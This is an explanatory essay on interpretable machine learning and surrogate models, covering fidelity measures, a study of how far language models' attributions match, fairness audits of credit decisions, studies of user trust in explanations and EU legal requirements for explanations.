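Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start. She reports that she had never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, despite working on many in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped her team find mistakes in the data and improve the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

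Others disagree about how far this generalizes. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems. *Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 article on medicine, considers a hypothetical readable model that catches 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one that catches 85%. It takes the case for the opaque model seriously, but argues that such differences often arise because too little work went into the readable one.

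*No silver bullet* makes a different objection, that even readable models need computed explanations. The tree from the first section shows why. An applicant who missed a payment and earns 10,000 follows the path "missed a payment, earns less than 45,000" to a refusal. But the tree refuses everyone who earns less than 20,000, so the missed payment made no difference to her. For trees and rule lists, an algorithm can quickly find and remove such redundant reasons. A redundant reason is also a smaller problem than a false one, because she is at least reading the model that refused her.

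### Same answers, different reasons

A surrogate that matches every decision has the same parity gap as the black box, but it may still give the wrong reasons.

Suppose a lender's black-box model refuses everyone who lives in a certain district, and a surrogate refuses everyone who earns less than 25,000. Among last year's 1,000 applicants, these happened to be the same people, so the surrogate's fidelity is 100%, overall and in every group. Yet an applicant who reads the surrogate's rule, finds a better-paid job and applies again without moving will be refused again. An auditor will see a rule about income, which a lender can defend much more easily than a rule about where people live.

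Surrogates can also make a model look worse than it is. In Rudin's example, the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate could use race to predict the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Her objection applies only to the explanation of the scores, not to any racial disparity in them, which would exist whether or not race is an input.

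Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how much language models' reasons differ when their answers match. Researchers who cannot inspect a closed model such as GPT-4o often study an open one and hope that their findings transfer. The surrogate in this study is therefore another language model, which is not interpretable and was not trained to copy the closed one.

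They compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded each model's log-odds for one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed, which shows how much the model relied on that sentence. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds, and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their changes in log-odds. The table gives medians over pairs of models.

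| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences, and even more often on different words. Noise does not explain the 0.451, because repeating the measurements gave at least 0.913. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons across all the benchmarks.

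The size of the difference is somewhat misleading, because most models give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, which alone produces a high correlation. Among questions with the same correct answer, the difference nearly disappears. In the last two rows it reverses, probably in part because the log-odds there are all on the same side of zero and have less room to vary together. There is stronger evidence that attribution fidelity was only moderate, so a researcher cannot infer it from agreement on answers.

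The average also hid large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the one-third of questions where a single sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method that counts shared words. In the other questions, the guess based on Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions where Qwen was a good guide to GPT-4o.

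Access to a model's workings does not automatically solve the problem. Attention patterns, which show how strongly a model connects different parts of a text, were very similar across the open models (median similarity 0.904), but they barely predicted which deletions would change another model's log-odds.

The language models in this study are all old, and nobody has shown that readable surrogates of credit models would behave the same way, but the method carries over easily. An auditor who can query the black box can change one feature of a real application and see whether the surrogate and the black box respond alike. In the district example, she could raise one refused applicant's income to 30,000. The surrogate would change its prediction and the black box would not, so a single query would reveal the difference despite the surrogate's perfect fidelity. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues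 showed that few researchers make this kind of comparison.

Another response is to build the surrogate from the model's internal signals. Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) note in *Latent Debate* that ordinary surrogates imitate only inputs and outputs. Their surrogate treats a language model's intermediate states as arguments for or against a statement and combines them by fixed rules into a verdict of true or false. It agreed with up to 97% of LLaMA-13B's decisions. That figure still measures only how often outputs match, so it cannot show that the language model combines its states by the same rules. Slightly better evidence is that strong disagreement among the arguments in the middle layers was linked to false answers from the model. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, so it loses one of the main conveniences of fidelity, which can otherwise be measured from inputs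 and outputs alone.

### From a sample to other cases

If the test cases are a random sample from a population, a surrogate's fidelity on them is a good estimate of its average fidelity across that population. For example, a surrogate that matches the black box on all 1,000 cases in a random sample very probably disagrees with it on less than 0.3% of the population.

A surrogate with high fidelity could still be wrong about every member of a small group. Suppose 0.2% of applicants have only a foreign credit history, and the black box refuses all of them while the surrogate approves them. The two models agree on everyone else. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 13.5% chance of including nobody from this group. Even if it includes the expected two, measured fidelity is 99.8%. An auditor can detect the error by testing more applicants with only a foreign credit history, but only if she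 thinks to look for them.

Fidelity can also fall when the population changes. Suppose that 60 of this year's 1,000 applicants are well-paid people who have just moved into the district whose residents the black box refuses. The surrogate approves them but still matches the black box on everyone else. Fidelity drops from 100% to 94% although neither model has changed. If 50 of the 60 belong to group B, which again has 400 of the 1,000 applicants, the surrogate now understates the parity gap by 0.108.

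*Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a similar problem with the accuracy of a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model performed very well at first but much worse on data from elsewhere, because it had learned to recognize an X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk. A surrogate that gave medical reasons might have agreed with the model at the original hospital, where use of the machine was correlated with illness, and disagreed with it at others.

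The strictest response is to stop relying on samples. Vidal and Ferry distinguish empirical fidelity from functional equivalence, which requires the surrogate and the black box to give the same answer for every input in a chosen domain. The surrogate in the district example would fail this test if the domain included a well-paid person living in the district. However, as the exact copies of tree ensembles showed, a surrogate that passes is often too large to read.

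### Averages over people

Overall fidelity can hide large differences between groups, as Balagopalan and colleagues found in their audit. Even equal fidelity in every group does not guarantee fairness, because the errors can favor one group and harm another.

A company could fix this by reporting each group's mean signed error, which would show how far the surrogate misstates the parity gap. But to calculate that error, the company needs each person's group and the black box's decision about them, which are enough to calculate the black box's parity gap directly.

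### Measuring the black box directly

The table shows what an auditor needs to know about each person to calculate four quantities.

| Quantity | Person's group | Black box's decision | Surrogate's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall fidelity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Group fidelity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surrogate's parity gap | Yes | No | Yes |
| Black box's parity gap | Yes | Yes | No |

Anyone who can compute group fidelity can therefore compute the black box's parity gap from the same data, without the surrogate. If the lender's 1,000 applicants are a random sample from a larger population, its gap of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.06. A surrogate with 93% fidelity could understate the gap by up to 0.175, even without sampling error.

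If an auditor doesn't have the black box's decisions and knows the surrogate's fidelity only from the company's report, she can ask the company for the black box's parity gap on the same people. The company already has the decisions, because it needed them to measure fidelity, so it may only need to add each person's group. The company could still report false figures or choose a convenient set of people, but it could also do this when reporting fidelity.

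Sometimes nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to. A surrogate doesn't help with this either, because computing its parity gap requires the same data. In the EU, part of the difficulty has been that data protection rules restrict the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, a new Article 4a broadens the legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The article has been in force since July 27, 2026.

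A surrogate can still be useful to an auditor who can afford only a limited number of queries. Suppose she has the features and groups of 100,000 past applicants but can query the black box about only 1,000 of them, chosen at random. She can run the surrogate on all 100,000, measure its signed errors on the 1,000, and correct its parity gap:

$$\text{estimated gap}(b) = \text{gap}(s) - (m_A - m_B).$$

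If the surrogate is wrong about 7% of each group, and group A again makes up 60% of the applicants, the margin of error falls from about 0.06 to a little over 0.03. The correction works even if the surrogate greatly understates the gap, as long as the 1,000 queried people were not in its training data. High fidelity helps because fewer errors make the correction more precise. However, the surrogate doesn't have to be readable for this purpose, so it serves as a copy of the model rather than an explanation of it.

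A readable surrogate is mainly useful for suggesting where a gap comes from. A parity gap of 0.20 does not show whether the black box disadvantages group B through missed payments, addresses or something else. If a surrogate refuses people who missed a payment, the auditor can test that explanation by removing the missed payments from some real applications and querying the black box again. The clinical audits by Liu and Yang suggest that such queries work well. Without them, the surrogate's explanation of the gap remains a guess, and an equally faithful surrogate might give a different explanation.

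### Fidelity and users' trust

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested whether people notice unfaithful explanations and trust them less. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave usable answers. Participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged the same tweets again with the help of a classifier that was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some participants saw the four words that mattered most to the classifier, some saw four words chosen at random, and some saw no explanation.

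To measure an explanation's fidelity, the researchers gave the classifier only the four highlighted words and checked whether its answer stayed the same. The answer stayed the same for 97% to 100% of tweets when the highlighted words were the important ones, and for 72% to 77% when they were random. The table gives participants' average trust scores from a questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | Important words | Random words | No explanation |
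| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than fidelity did. Explanations made of random words lowered trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy, but people trusted the one with 97% accuracy equally whether its explanations used important or random words. When a system is usually right, its users may not notice that its explanations are meaningless.

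Participants' behavior did not match their questionnaire answers. When the 97%-accurate classifier was wrong, participants who had been right switched to its answer 36% of the time if they saw the important words, 17% if they saw random words and 6% if they saw none. Faithful explanations made people more likely to follow a mistake. Each participant had only about one chance to switch this way, so the percentages are imprecise, and Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure of trust ambiguous.

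They also conclude that high-fidelity explanations cannot trick people into trusting a bad classifier. But their bad classifier was wrong about 97% of tweets, and participants could check its answers by reading the tweets. An auditor cannot check a lender's decisions as easily.

Later studies also give reasons not to use trust as a substitute for fidelity. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), people judged the fat content of food with an AI's advice. Explanations raised the share of correct answers from 68% to 74%, and people trusted the AI more when its explanations used general rules than when they used examples. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), people found explanations computed from the model less helpful than ones written by humans, but performed best with the computed ones. The researchers suggest that people checked the answers more carefully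 when the explanations were less convincing.

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people reported less trust when a language model gave deliberately unfaithful explanations. This is the most encouraging evidence that readers can detect low fidelity, but the study measured only self-reported trust.

Three studies from 2026 concern reliance on AI more than fidelity:

- *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that people relied on an AI significantly more than a control group did only when explanations gave a range of values that would change the decision. The effect disappeared when key features were hidden from them.
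- *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem were the most likely to accept a wrong answer when a short explanation came with it.
- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations tended to trust it more, and people who used its evidence tended to trust it less. One participant explained: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

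A better test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) asked participants to predict how an AI would classify images. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised the match between participants' predictions and the AI's answers from about 33% to 47%. When it was right, the match was already about 86% and explanations did not improve it. People tend to assume that an AI will be right, so an explanation is most informative when the AI is wrong. None of these studies ran a similar test for auditors, which would give them a surrogate and ask them to estimate the black box's parity gap.

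### Legal standards

EU law requires explanations to be accurate and understandable but sets no minimum fidelity. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment on the refused phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" but rules out a detailed description of every step because it would not be concise and intelligible enough. A short surrogate could be simple enough and still be inaccurate. According to the Austrian court, the information given to the customer indicated very good credit, while the actual assessment treated her as not creditworthy. That court's expert had wanted the company to disclose a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check its account. This is close to a fidelity test. Article 86 of the AI Act, which provides a right to an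 explanation, does not set a minimum fidelity either. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general start date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas notes that sections 1 to 3 of chapter III, which include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, are delayed to December 2, 2027. It is therefore unclear how much the right helps a refused borrower before then.
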